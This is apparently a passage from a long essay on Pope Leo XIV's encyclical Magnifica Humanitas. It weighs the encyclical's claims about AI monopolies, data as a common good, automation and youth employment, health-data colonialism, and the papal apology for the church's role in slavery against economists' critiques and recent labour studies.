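In paragraph 110, he defines disarming AI to cover more than weapons. It means freeing AI from the mentality of "armed" competition, in which companies and states race for better algorithms and bigger datasets to gain commercial or geopolitical dominance. It also means rejecting the assumption that technical power "automatically confers the right to govern", ending monopolistic control, and opening the technology to debate and to different cultures. He says that he isn't rejecting technology, and that "merely regulating it is insufficient".

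The nuclear comparison fits the general idea of public control but not the details. Governments can count warheads and send inspectors to check that the other side has dismantled them. It would be hard to tell whether a company or a country had disarmed in this sense, because there is no similar way to check a mentality.

Atkinson compares the proposal to telling the West to disarm in the face of the Soviet Union. He argues that China's government would never slow down and that its victory in AI would have terrible consequences for Western freedom. This objection is partly misplaced, because breaking up a monopoly or opening a model's ethical rules to debate would not necessarily slow anyone down. But Leo XIV also defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" in paragraph 106, and he wants politics to be able to slow things down when everything is accelerating. A country that did this alone would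 run the risk Atkinson describes. An agreement between rivals would reduce that risk, and even Atkinson thinks the United States and China can and should cooperate on some safety questions.

### Monopolies and regulation

Leo XIV writes of "the new monopolies of AI", a description that is hard to defend under competition law. ITIF notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done well without the private data that Google, Meta and Alibaba hold, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing with each other and with IBM and Oracle. Nvidia has an edge in chips, but ITIF expects Amazon and AMD to challenge it. Atkinson calls such industries "competitive oligopolies", meaning that a few large firms compete hard for customers.

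The word "monopolies" was therefore a poor choice, at least in its strict economic sense. The pope's worry could still be valid, because competition among five firms can keep prices low and still leave everyone else with no say in how the technology works, and Leo XIV's main concern is who sets the terms. Atkinson asks why companies that care only about profit would deny sales to anyone. They wouldn't turn away a customer who can pay, but when Leo XIV writes about exclusion, he has in mind people who cannot pay.

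The most careful economic criticism comes from Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He used to be the top lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. In *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing*, Abbott (2026) calls the worry about concentration legitimate but thinks heavy regulation would make concentration worse. Large companies can afford compliance staff, audits and lobbyists, while start-ups, universities and churches often cannot, so complicated rules could protect today's leaders from new competitors.

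His second worry about treating data as a common good is that, if public bodies control it, politicians may hand out access as a favour or use the data for surveillance. He draws on public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies politicians and officials as people with incentives of their own. He thinks Leo XIV writes as though the state were a neutral guardian.

Abbott's first point is a good argument against badly designed rules. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying the heaviest duties only to companies above a certain size. His own proposals include interoperability, which lets competing systems work together, and legal rights against specific harms. A law requiring interoperability would limit owners' control of their platforms to benefit everyone else, which is fairly close to the idea in paragraph 67.

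Not all market-minded Catholics share these objections. Stephen Barrows, the chief operating officer of the Acton Institute, calls the encyclical "magnificent". In *The Economics of Magnifica Humanitas* (Barrows, 2026), he values free exchange as a source of wealth but agrees with the pope that freedom is fragile when people depend on opaque algorithms and those who control them.

### Cooperatives

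Nathan Schneider, a Catholic media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, would rather change who owns AI than regulate its present owners. He has long campaigned for cooperative technology platforms, and the encyclical fits that cause. *Two popes, two industrial revolutions* (Schneider, 2026) starts with what Catholics did after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical, which gave no detailed plan for spreading ownership. In the United States, the priest and economist John A. Ryan argued for cooperatives, which are businesses that their workers, customers or suppliers own together. He later became an adviser to the New Deal, President Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s, which supported farm cooperatives, rural electricity associations and credit unions. In Spain, a priest founded Mondragon, now the world's largest network of worker cooperatives. Schneider calls it "a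 direct result" of *Rerum Novarum*, which seems a little strong for something that began in the 1950s.

He then gives current examples in AI:

- Land O'Lakes, a large American farmers' cooperative, has built AI tools that advise its members using data they own together.
- Transkribus, a European service that transcribes historical documents, belongs to research institutions that train its software collectively.
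- Apertus is a Swiss model from a collaboration between government and universities, with fully documented designs and data sources. Some of its developers have set up a cooperative through which users own their interface with the model.

Schneider also suggests that governments could encourage such forms of ownership, or even require them in high-risk industries like AI. Others had similar ideas before the encyclical. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a report in which Trebor Scholz and Stefano Tortorici argue that the struggle over AI has to go beyond ethical guidelines to who owns and governs it.

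The examples show that people can manage data as a shared good when they already have something in common. Farmers in one cooperative have similar problems and an organisation they trust, but the users of a general chatbot have neither, and it is hard to imagine how millions of them would run the chatbot together. Cooperatives would also struggle to raise the billions that the largest data centres cost, since they cannot offer outside investors control of the business. Schneider's model therefore looks promising for data and specialised tools, but much less so for computing power. Apertus suggests that public money could pay for some of that computing power.

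### What Leo XIV leaves open

Leo XIV says that taxation should help correct the imbalances that concentrated wealth and power create, but he proposes no rate. He gives no rule for deciding when a company has become too powerful or what a competition authority should do about it. He also does not say whether a state, a cooperative, a trust or an international body would hold data as a common good.

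Risse, a sympathetic reader, says that the encyclical offers "the architectural vision but not the scaffolding". He does not expect a pope to write regulations, but he thinks Leo XIV could have endorsed something like the European Union's AI Act, as Leo XIII endorsed trade unions. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *World must carefully consider AI’s purpose*, calls for antitrust action against the dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements human workers, and rights for workers and citizens over data. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026), he also thinks the pope did not press hard enough on what AI is being designed to do. In *What Pope Leo XIV’s Encyclical Tells Us About Digital Service Taxes*, tax lawyers say that the encyclical's view of data fits the reasoning behind the taxes that a growing number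 of countries have imposed on large digital companies.

Some of this vagueness is deliberate, since Leo XIV said at the presentation that the church has no technical answers. It also lets readers with different views find what they expect in the same paragraphs. Atkinson sees an attack on intellectual property and Schneider sees support for cooperatives, though the wording doesn't require either reading.

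On 28 August 2026, Leo XIV spoke to an international institute for the study of public administration, of which the Holy See is a member. In *Audience with members of the “Institut International des Sciences Administratives”*, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI tools are unfortunately in the hands of major economic and technological players and that "the State struggles to regulate" them. In the encyclical he had asked for a political system that "does not abdicate its responsibility", which sounds like a complaint that politicians lack the will to act, whereas in August he was talking about their ability. This makes his proposal to manage data as a common good harder to carry out, because a state that cannot keep up with the companies now would need far more expertise and legal power. He called for an ethical framework and encouraged the institute to continue its research, but again proposed no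 specific law.

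## The encyclical on work and inequality

Leo XIV's argument about work concerns nearly everyone, including people who may find his argument about who should own data and chips remote. He makes it in paragraphs 148 to 169 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which combine moral teaching with claims about the labour market that economists can check. In the six months after he published the encyclical, researchers in the United States, France and Canada released large studies of AI's effect on jobs.

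### Why cash payments are only part of the answer

In paragraph 149, Leo XIV treats work as more than a source of income, which is an old idea in Catholic teaching. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II distinguished what a worker produces from how the work affects the worker, and gave priority to the worker. A carpenter who makes a table gets paid, but she also becomes better at carpentry and does something useful for the neighbour who ordered it. If a machine makes the table and the state sends her the same sum each month, she keeps the income but loses the chance to improve her skill and be useful to her neighbour.

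Leo XIV argues in paragraph 154 that cash payments cannot be the whole answer to unemployment. Some technology executives have proposed a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, to make up for the jobs that AI replaces. Leo XIV's position does not rule out such a payment. Francis also wrote in *Laudato Si'* that giving money to the poor should be a provisional solution, yet during the pandemic in 2020 he said it might be time to consider a universal basic wage. Catholics can support a basic income as long as they don't treat it as a reason to stop worrying about jobs.

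Part of this argument can be tested. If work gives people something besides money, losing a job should hurt more than the lost income can explain. The economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann looked at this in 1998, using a survey that followed the same Germans for years. They found that unemployment reduced people's satisfaction with life, and that the lost income accounted for only a small part of the fall.

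In 2014, however, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used the same survey to show that long-term unemployed people became noticeably more satisfied when they reached retirement, even though they still had no job. This suggests that much of the harm comes from failing to do what society expects of people of working age. If so, unemployment might be easier to bear in a society where few people had jobs.

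A writer at Catholic Stand, an American Catholic website, complains that on work Leo XIV falls back on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", such as fair pay and the dignity of the worker. A right to a fair wage is no use to someone nobody needs to hire, but *Laborem Exercens* counts any human activity as work, paid or not, including nursing a sick parent or running a choir. If AI did most paid jobs, people would still need something worthwhile to do, but most could no longer earn a living from it. They would then have to rely on cash payments much more than Leo XIV wants.

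### Fast automation and partial automation

In paragraph 153, Leo XIV says that rich societies automate quickly, while poorer ones combine underpaid labour with partial technology. One reason to expect this is that a company gains little by replacing a worker who costs less than the machine. An insurer in Toronto may buy software that handles claims from start to finish, and its clerks lose their jobs. A company in a low-wage city may buy only a cheap app that assigns and times tasks, so its clerks keep their jobs, still on low pay but under worse terms. Data workers, who label examples for AI companies, are the case closest to AI itself.

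Employment statistics would measure only the first of these harms. Leo XIV covers the second in paragraph 150, repeating the Vatican's earlier warning that AI often makes workers adapt to machines.

### What he asks for

Leo XIV is somewhat more specific about work than he is about ownership. He makes four main demands:

- Whenever employers introduce automation, they should protect jobs and retrain workers, and others should be able to verify that they have done so (paragraph 156).
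- People should be able to contest decisions that algorithms make about them.
- Societies should invest in access, so that more people can benefit from the technology.
- Taxes should correct the imbalances that concentrated wealth creates (paragraph 164).

The word "verifiable" makes the first demand stronger than anything about work in the Rome Call, whose signatories report on themselves. A company could meet this demand by publishing how many people did a job before and after it installed the software, and what happened to those who left. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed about 200 studies of employment programmes and found that training had little effect at first but better results two or three years later. Displaced workers who retrain would need an income in the meantime, so Leo XIV's approach needs cash payments too.

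Being able to contest an algorithm's decision matters most to people who are effectively managed by an app. A delivery rider whose account stops working may not know why, or whom to ask. The European Union's directive on platform work already gives such workers a right to an explanation and a human review of important decisions, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Leo XIV's demand is therefore realistic, at least in places with a strong regulator.

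A tax reform that stopped rewarding employers for replacing people would fit Leo XIV's purpose. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. With such a gap, a company can save money by automating a job even when the machine is no better than the worker.

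### Fairness before redistribution

Leo XIV claims in paragraph 162 that justice concerns production as well as later redistribution. Benedict XVI made much the same point in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), writing that economic life must respect justice "from the outset" and not just afterwards.

Many economists would argue that a country should first produce as much as it can, by whatever method is cheapest, and then use taxes and benefits to share the result. In their view, interfering with production leaves less to share.

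Suppose two towns each have a factory. In one, the owner replaces all the workers with machines, and the government taxes his profits to support them. In the other, the owner and the workers agree to use machines that make the workers more productive, and wages rise. Although incomes could end up the same in both towns, the second is better off by Leo XIV's reasoning, because its people have work and had a say in the change. They also depend less on a future government's willingness to keep paying them. His argument about ownership is similar, since it concerns who sets the terms as well as who gets the money.

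The claim about dependence is partly about politics. If governments reliably shared the gains, the economists' approach would look better, but it would still leave out the value of the work itself.

### Separating facts from morals

Most of these paragraphs contain something that evidence can test and something that it cannot settle:

| Paragraph | Evidence can test | Evidence cannot settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
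| 149, 154 | Whether losing work harms people apart from the lost income | Whether society owes everyone a chance to work |
| 151 | Whether AI is reducing jobs and pay | How much hardship the gains could justify |
| 153 | Whether poorer countries get partial automation and low pay | Who should bear the cost of improving those jobs |
| 156 | Whether retraining gets people back into work | Whether employers owe it to them |
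| 162 | Whether governments share the gains later | Whether an unfair process matters if final incomes are fair |

The warning about jobs and pay in paragraph 151 is the easiest to test. The three large studies of 2026 cover only rich countries, so they neither support nor contradict paragraph 153.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The sample is a fixed set of firms followed from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

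They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

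Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Base pay did not adjust in the same way, which counts against the part of paragraph 151 about wages. But pay data cover only people with jobs. Graduates who aren't hired earn nothing and don't lower the average wage, so young people's incomes could fall while their pay rates stay the same.

The paper states clearly that it has not shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks after adjusting for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it persists when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to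 replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do them, a pattern that high interest rates would not obviously produce.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

### Permanent jobs in France

The French results look similar at first. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France released on 8 October 2026, compared permanent hiring across more than 1,500 occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen since November 2022 by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 percentage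 points. The gap was much smaller for older workers.

Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported in its headline a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people. The figure measures a fall in permanent hires, not a net loss of jobs, and does not show how many young people found temporary work instead. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms reporting intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. People who already had jobs were keeping them for longer, which by itself leaves fewer vacancies for newcomers.

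This study therefore supports a warning about young people's access to secure jobs, but not a claim that AI has reduced employment overall.

Both studies also show a problem with the demand in paragraph 156 that companies protect and retrain workers when they automate. This helps existing employees, but so far the people losing out seem to be those the companies never hired. Strict protection for existing staff could even make employers more reluctant to hire new graduates. A commitment to keep a certain number of entry-level jobs would probably help young people more, and outsiders could verify it just as easily.

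### A different result from Canada

CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study from the end of October. Its researchers used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64, from January 2006 to August 2026. They compared the rates at which people started and left jobs in the six months before ChatGPT and in the latest six months. They found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or increased departures, including among the young.

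Among people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. One would expect the opposite if AI were the main cause. In coding-intensive jobs the rate dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%, but co-author Tahsin Mehdi pointed out that it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

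The study is good evidence against blaming AI for all of Canada's youth unemployment. It is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because other factors were also affecting the jobs it uses for comparison. Mehdi mentions American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth. Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that the weakness in the youth labour market was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by the middle of the year. Teenagers often work in shops and restaurants, where AI can do relatively little. If hiring there collapsed for other reasons, that could hide a smaller effect of AI on office jobs.

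The Bank of Canada also used the Labour Force Survey and reached a less reassuring conclusion. It found that getting work had become harder for unemployed people in highly exposed occupations than in others, while the rates at which people lost or left jobs stayed about equal. But it measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI may explain only part of it.

The American and French studies support paragraph 151 on jobs for the young but not on jobs in general, and the Canadian study supports it on neither. Only the American study has a clear result on pay, and it goes against the pope's claim. If paragraph 151 is a warning about the future, these results neither confirm nor refute it. Genre and Parpais analysed an early 2026 Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, mainly in support functions,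 and they expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

### Acemoglu's criticism

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, welcomed the encyclical but thought it did not go far enough. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, published in the online magazine Social Europe in June 2026, he agrees with Leo XIV that technology is never neutral. But he objects that the pope does not challenge the AI industry's basic aim, which is to build machines that imitate people and can do everything a person can.

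Acemoglu would prefer machines that do what people cannot. An electrician would use AI to diagnose a fault and a nurse would use it to help interpret symptoms, so both could do more. He compares this to a basketball team whose players win because they have different skills. The American payroll study gives his view some support, since young people's employment fell mainly where AI replaced tasks.

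He also rejects the reply that governments can automate first and redistribute later. He argues that this approach has a poor record, because four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top and eliminated many middle-skill jobs, while productivity growth was disappointing. Paragraph 162 needs this kind of evidence, although a defender of redistribution could say that governments never seriously tried to redistribute the gains.

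The essay's summary calls for moving beyond "moral exhortation" to antitrust enforcement, regulation of autonomous weapons and public investment in AI that serves people. An appeal to conscience is unlikely to change much when a company's competitors can ignore it. Antitrust law could weaken the firms that now set the direction of research, and public money could pay for tools that private investors neglect.

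Leo XIV could reply that he does more than exhort, because he asks for taxes and for verifiable protection of jobs. He also touches on design. In a line that Acemoglu quotes, he complains that workers must adapt to machines when developers could be "designing machines to work with those who work". A pope can also reasonably leave the details of competition law to legislators.

But Acemoglu is right about the gap, because neither retraining nor wider access would do much to produce a different kind of AI. Retraining starts after someone has decided to automate, and wider access gives more people the AI that companies have already chosen to build.

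Unlike Acemoglu's argument, Leo XIV's does not get weaker as machines become better at what people do. Acemoglu argues that imitating people is inefficient because human and machine intelligence are so different. If work matters for the worker's own sake, as Leo holds, there is a reason to design AI around people even when full automation would be cheaper.

### An economist who expects broad gains

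Philippe Aghion, who shared the same prize in 2025, is much more hopeful about automation. With Céline Antonin, Simon Bunel and Xavier Jaravel, he studied French manufacturing from 1994 to 2015. They found that plants and firms that automated more later employed more people, including unskilled industrial workers. Automation lowered costs, which let firms cut prices with some of the savings. Customers then bought more, so the firms needed more staff. They concluded that workers, consumers and owners could all share the gains.

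Aghion and Bunel estimated in 2024, by comparison with earlier technological revolutions, that AI could add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Acemoglu's estimate that year was less than 0.7% in total over the ten years. Bunel also co-wrote the Banque de France post about falling youth hiring. The two findings are compatible, since total employment can hold up or grow while young people find it harder to get a first job.

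DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, says that researchers cannot yet determine whether AI replaces more work than it creates, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. Aghion's optimism is therefore a reasonable forecast but not an established result.

Leo XIV could accept Aghion's findings and still ask who loses out. In the French factories, automation raised industry-wide employment only in industries that faced international competition, so some of the new jobs may have been taken from workers abroad.

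He could also ask whether the savings will reach customers this time. The firms in the survey that Genre and Parpais analysed expected AI to make them more productive but did not expect to cut their prices significantly. If prices stay the same, customers have no new reason to buy more, and owners or remaining staff keep most of the gain. The managers may be wrong, because competitors can force them to lower prices.

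Elsewhere in the encyclical, Leo XIV defends adopting AI more slowly. A slower pace would give workers time to retrain and governments time to write rules. But if Aghion is right, it would also delay cheaper goods and new jobs, including for the poor people Leo most wants to protect.

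## What the pope said about colonialism, and what the headlines made of it

Leo XIV mentions poorer countries only briefly in his paragraphs on work, but he returns to them in paragraphs 172 to 179 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he compares parts of the digital economy with slavery and then with colonialism. Two weeks after the encyclical came out, an American radio network ran a headline that made the colonialism comparison more strongly than he had.

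### How paragraph 178 works

Leo XIV writes in paragraph 173 about the hidden labour behind AI and the mining that supplies its hardware. In paragraphs 174 to 177 he connects present-day exploitation with the history of slavery, including the church's part in it. He turns to colonialism in paragraph 178, which is mainly about health data, and sets out duties for companies and investors in paragraph 179.

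The argument of paragraph 178 has roughly five steps:

1. Someone collects health records, genetic data and population statistics in fragile regions that have little geopolitical importance, often "under the pretext of aid, research or innovation".
2. They combine and analyse the data, which makes it much more useful.
3. They use it to train predictive models, guide investment and anticipate crises.
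4. They can then shape needs and markets, which gives them "a structural leverage over the future" of the people the data describes.
5. That leverage includes power over medicines and investment, so outsiders help to determine "who and what is deemed to matter".

Suppose a foreign foundation gives a poor country's clinics free software for patient records, and the records end up on a server abroad. A company uses the records to train a model that predicts where diseases will spread and which treatments will work. A drug maker uses the predictions to decide which drug to develop, and chooses one for a disease that richer customers also have. The patients, whose records helped train the model, had no say in that choice, and their government may struggle to afford the drug.

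Leo XIV calls such data the new "rare earths" of power, after a group of metals used in electronics and electric motors. The comparison is imperfect because a mine loses the ore it sells, while a clinic still has its records after somebody copies them. But the country loses bargaining power, because a foreign company that already has a copy doesn't need to offer anything in return for one.

The patients' signatures would not be enough to show that the terms were fair. A mother who accepts a clinic's terms to get her child treated is in much the same position as Leo XIII's worker, who accepted a low wage in order to eat. Health data also raises a problem that wages do not, because one patient's record is worth very little and the leverage comes from having a whole population's records, which no single patient can agree to share on the country's behalf.

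"Pretext" is the harshest word in the paragraph because it implies that the collectors' stated purpose is not their real one. A clinic that records tuberculosis cases so it can treat them is not using a pretext, even if someone later trains a model on its files. Showing that collectors "often" use pretexts would take evidence of their intentions, which is hard to get.

Too little data can also harm people. In 2019 the geneticists Giorgio Sirugo, Scott Williams and Sarah Tishkoff reported that about 78% of the people in studies linking genes to disease had European ancestry, and only about 2% had African ancestry. Tests based on such studies can work less well for people without European ancestry. Leo XIV's complaint still holds, because it concerns who controls the data and what they do with it. But a government that banned all exports of health data in response could hurt its own patients.

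### The speech of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Leo XIV spoke to the network of Catholic legislators he had addressed a year earlier. This time their theme was AI. He warned of "new forms of technological dependence, with poorer nations increasingly reliant on wealthier ones", and asked for vigilance "lest innovation become another vehicle for ideological or economic colonialism". He cited paragraphs 178 and 179 in support.

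Paragraph 178 of the encyclical is about something valuable leaving the poorer country, while the August speech adds a worry about what such a country has to get from abroad. A government could keep every medical record at home and still depend on a foreign AI system to run its tax office. Leo XIV also distinguishes dependence, which AI's rapid development risks creating, from colonialism, which could follow if nobody is careful.

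Leo XIV probably uses "ideological" colonialism to mean something close to what Francis called "ideological colonization". Francis used that phrase in January 2015 to describe rich donors attaching their own views on family and sexuality to their aid. He gave the example of an education minister who was offered a loan to build schools for the poor, on condition that the schools used a textbook teaching "gender theory". A country whose schools rely on a foreign chatbot similarly imports the developer's decisions about what to tell children. In the speech that mentioned ideological colonialism, Leo also asked for oversight to ensure that no single ideology or interest dictates the values in AI systems.

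He told the legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", and asked for laws that protect privacy and shield users from exploitation. He did not propose a rule on sending health data abroad, although legislators could write one.

Leo XIV had now made the comparison twice in three months, which gives it somewhat more weight under the test in *Lumen Gentium* than a single remark would have.

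### Did he call AI firms a new form of colonialism?

The American network NPR broadcast an interview about the encyclical on 9 June 2026. KANW, a New Mexico station that carried it, published the transcript under the headline *Pope Leo calls AI firms a new form of colonialism*. The presenter, Steve Inskeep, described the pope's words more carefully than the headline did. He said that the pope had warned of AI "becoming a new form of colonialism", meaning that companies would exploit "people's data and other things". His guest was Karen Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* makes a similar comparison.

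Two days later NPR had an updated version with a new title, which the San Diego station KPBS carries on its site as *AI development is driving economic inequality, says tech critic Karen Hao* (2026). The new title doesn't mention the pope, and the opening sentence refers to his warning that AI "risks becoming" a new form of colonialism. The change may not have been a correction, since editors often retitle an interview to feature the guest.

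The first headline has two faults. Leo XIV names no company in paragraph 178. He writes about "those who control the health data of entire peoples", who could be companies, governments, universities or aid agencies. Aid and research, two of the three pretexts he lists, are not mainly the business of AI firms. He also condemns a practice, not a type of organisation, so an AI firm that has never handled a poor country's medical records is not guilty of it.

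The headline's link to companies does have some basis in the encyclical. In paragraphs 5 and 95, Leo XIV connects the power of digital technology with private firms, and much of his argument about ownership concerns them too. He also discusses the duties of companies and investors directly after the passage on colonialism. In August he cited paragraph 95 when he described a "subtle form of domination" in which algorithms determine who is seen and platforms shape public debate without accountability. Someone who reads the whole encyclical can reasonably conclude that technology companies are among those he has in mind, and probably the main ones. But this is an inference from several paragraphs, and the word "calls" in the headline presents it as something he said.

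The softer wording, "risks becoming", is also flawed, because Leo XIV writes in the present tense that entire regions "are currently subjected to" the new extraction and that colonialism "assumes new forms". The first headline was closer to him on this point than the corrected text. "Risks" suits the August speech better, and Gioino (2026) used it for that speech in Fortune's *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*. That headline omits only the word "ideological" and the poorer nations. SMA, an Irish missionary society with long experience in Africa, ended the title of its *Magnifica humanitas” and the risk of the digital age* with the digital age becoming "colonial in another form", which avoids accusing any particular group.

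| Text | Who or what is responsible | How certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragraph 178, May | Whoever controls the health data of entire peoples | Happening now |
| NPR headline, 9 June (KANW) | AI firms | Happening now |
| NPR's later text, 11 June (KPBS) | AI | A risk |
| Speech to legislators, 21 August | Innovation that leaves poorer nations reliant on wealthier ones | A risk |
| Fortune headline, 25 August (Gioino) | AI | A risk |

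The interview may have misled listeners more than the headline did. Hao's examples were protests against data centres in the US, and laid-off American lawyers and doctors who now label data for AI companies. These examples don't fit paragraph 178, where Leo XIV is writing about fragile regions whose people have little influence in the world. He would probably still sympathise with the Americans, who may have serious grievances. A fair headline would have been "Pope says taking poor regions' health data is a new form of colonialism".

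### Is the church a poor witness?

Hao also pointed out that religion was a "deeply integral part" of how the old empires expanded. This is awkward for a pope who accuses others of colonialism, because his predecessors gave Portugal written permission to conquer and enslave people.

Winfield and Santalucia (2026) summarise the history in the Associated Press article *Pope Leo XIV makes historic apology for Vatican's role in legitimizing slavery*. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V issued the bull (formal papal decree) *Dum Diversas*, which gave the Portuguese king the right to conquer Muslims, pagans and other "infidels" anywhere, to take their land and goods, and "to reduce their persons to perpetual slavery". He issued a second bull, *Romanus Pontifex*, in 1455. Three later popes confirmed or renewed these permissions, the last in 1514, according to Christopher Kellerman, a Jesuit priest who has written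 a history of the church and slavery. The two bulls became the basis of the "doctrine of discovery", the theory that Christian rulers could claim land in Africa and the Americas where other people already lived.

The Vatican's defenders point to *Sublimis Deus*, a 1537 bull in which Paul III declared that Indigenous peoples must keep their freedom and property. The bull was a real change but weak in practice. A year later, Paul III withdrew the penalties meant to enforce it after Charles V, the king of Spain, objected.

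In March 2023 two Vatican departments formally repudiated the doctrine of discovery. They said it was "not part of the teaching of the Catholic Church", as the National Catholic Register reported, and that the papal documents behind it had never expressed the Catholic faith. A Vatican press release, reproduced in Salt + Light Media's *Church defends Indigenous peoples* (2023), described the bulls as political documents that others had used for immoral acts. This is hard to reconcile with the text of *Dum Diversas*, which itself gave permission to enslave people.

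The Vatican's *Joint Statement on the “Doctrine of Discovery”* (2023) also says that popes had condemned slavery "in the course of history". Leo XIV is more critical of the church in paragraph 176, where he says that church institutions had slaves in antiquity and the Middle Ages, and that the Holy See "intervened several times in order to regulate and legitimize forms of subjugation", sometimes including the enslavement of "infidels". He says the church took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery was wholly incompatible with human dignity. He calls this "a wound in Christian memory" and writes, "For this, in the name of the church, I sincerely ask for pardon."

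Earlier popes had apologised for what individual Christians did. John Paul II asked Africans for forgiveness in Cameroon in 1985 but did not mention the popes. According to the Associated Press, no pope before Leo XIV had publicly acknowledged his predecessors' part in authorising slavery.

He softens the admission by noting that the popes were responding to the requests of sovereigns, and by saying that nobody can judge their decisions by today's standards. The second point is only partly convincing, since some people objected at the time. JURIST's *After Pope Leo’s Slavery Apology, the Harder Reckoning Begins* (2026), a commentary by the Ghanaian law graduate Cecilia Akoko Attiogbe Atayi, mentions Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish friar who condemned the brutality of the conquest. Yet even las Casas, one of the best critics of the time, overlooked a terrible injustice when he recommended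 bringing African slaves to the Americas to spare the Indigenous people. He later regretted it bitterly.

Catholics still argue about how much the church should admit. CAPP-USA, a lay group that promotes Catholic social teaching, rejects both the claim that the church always clearly condemned slavery and the claim that it simply endorsed it. Catholics also disagree about instructions on slavery in Ethiopia that the Vatican's doctrinal office issued in 1866, a year after the United States abolished slavery. Leo XIV cites these instructions in a footnote. Kellerman thinks the instructions' reasoning sounds almost exactly like that of American slaveholders. Tom Nash, a Catholic apologist, calls this comparison untenable because the office insisted on certain rights for people in servitude.

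The claim about data could still be true, and anyone can check who holds a country's medical records without trusting the pope. The papacy's history matters more where the facts are unclear and he is asking people to rely on his judgment, because the fifteenth-century bulls were also papal judgments about the politics of their day, and they were disastrous.

### Why he put the apology in a letter about AI

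Leo XIV put the apology in the same document as his argument about AI. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke at the launch, gives a reason in Catholic News Service's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory* (2026). She thinks he does not want the church to be apologising again in a hundred years for ignoring today's slavery, and that he has to deal with the past to speak about the present with authority. Leo XIV writes that the church must condemn trafficking linked to the digital revolution if it wants "to avoid the need to ask for pardon again".

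Leo XIV uses the church's failure as evidence that educated people with high ideals can live beside a great injustice for centuries and find reasons to permit it. Portugal's kings presented their conquests as a way of spreading Christianity, and he thinks some of today's data collectors present their data collection as aid. The church once accepted such a justification, so it has good reason to be suspicious of the new one. That doesn't prove the new justification is false, since some aid is genuine.

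Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, offers a more scholarly explanation. Leo XIII became the first pope to use the term "human dignity" when he condemned slavery in 1888. Dignity is also the main principle of the encyclical on AI, so including slavery connects its history with the rest of Catholic social teaching. Commonweal considers this a likelier motive than Leo XIV's own family history, although genealogical research by Henry Louis Gates Jr. found both slaveholders and enslaved people among his ancestors.

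Some people who had long wanted an apology agreed that it affects the pope's credibility on AI. Anthea Butler, a historian of religion, told the Associated Press that he needed to atone for the church's complicity to speak credibly about "technological enslavement". Kellerman said the admission had strengthened the church's moral credibility, though he had "quibbles with the wording" and hoped for a fuller document later.

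### What critics still find missing

Bishop Edward Braxton (2026), in *Paragraph 176 of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and Pope Leo XIV’s apology*, calls the apology "long overdue". Its placement helps Leo XIV's argument about AI, but Braxton worries that people who only skim papal documents will miss the apology, because it takes up one paragraph in the second half of a long letter about something else.

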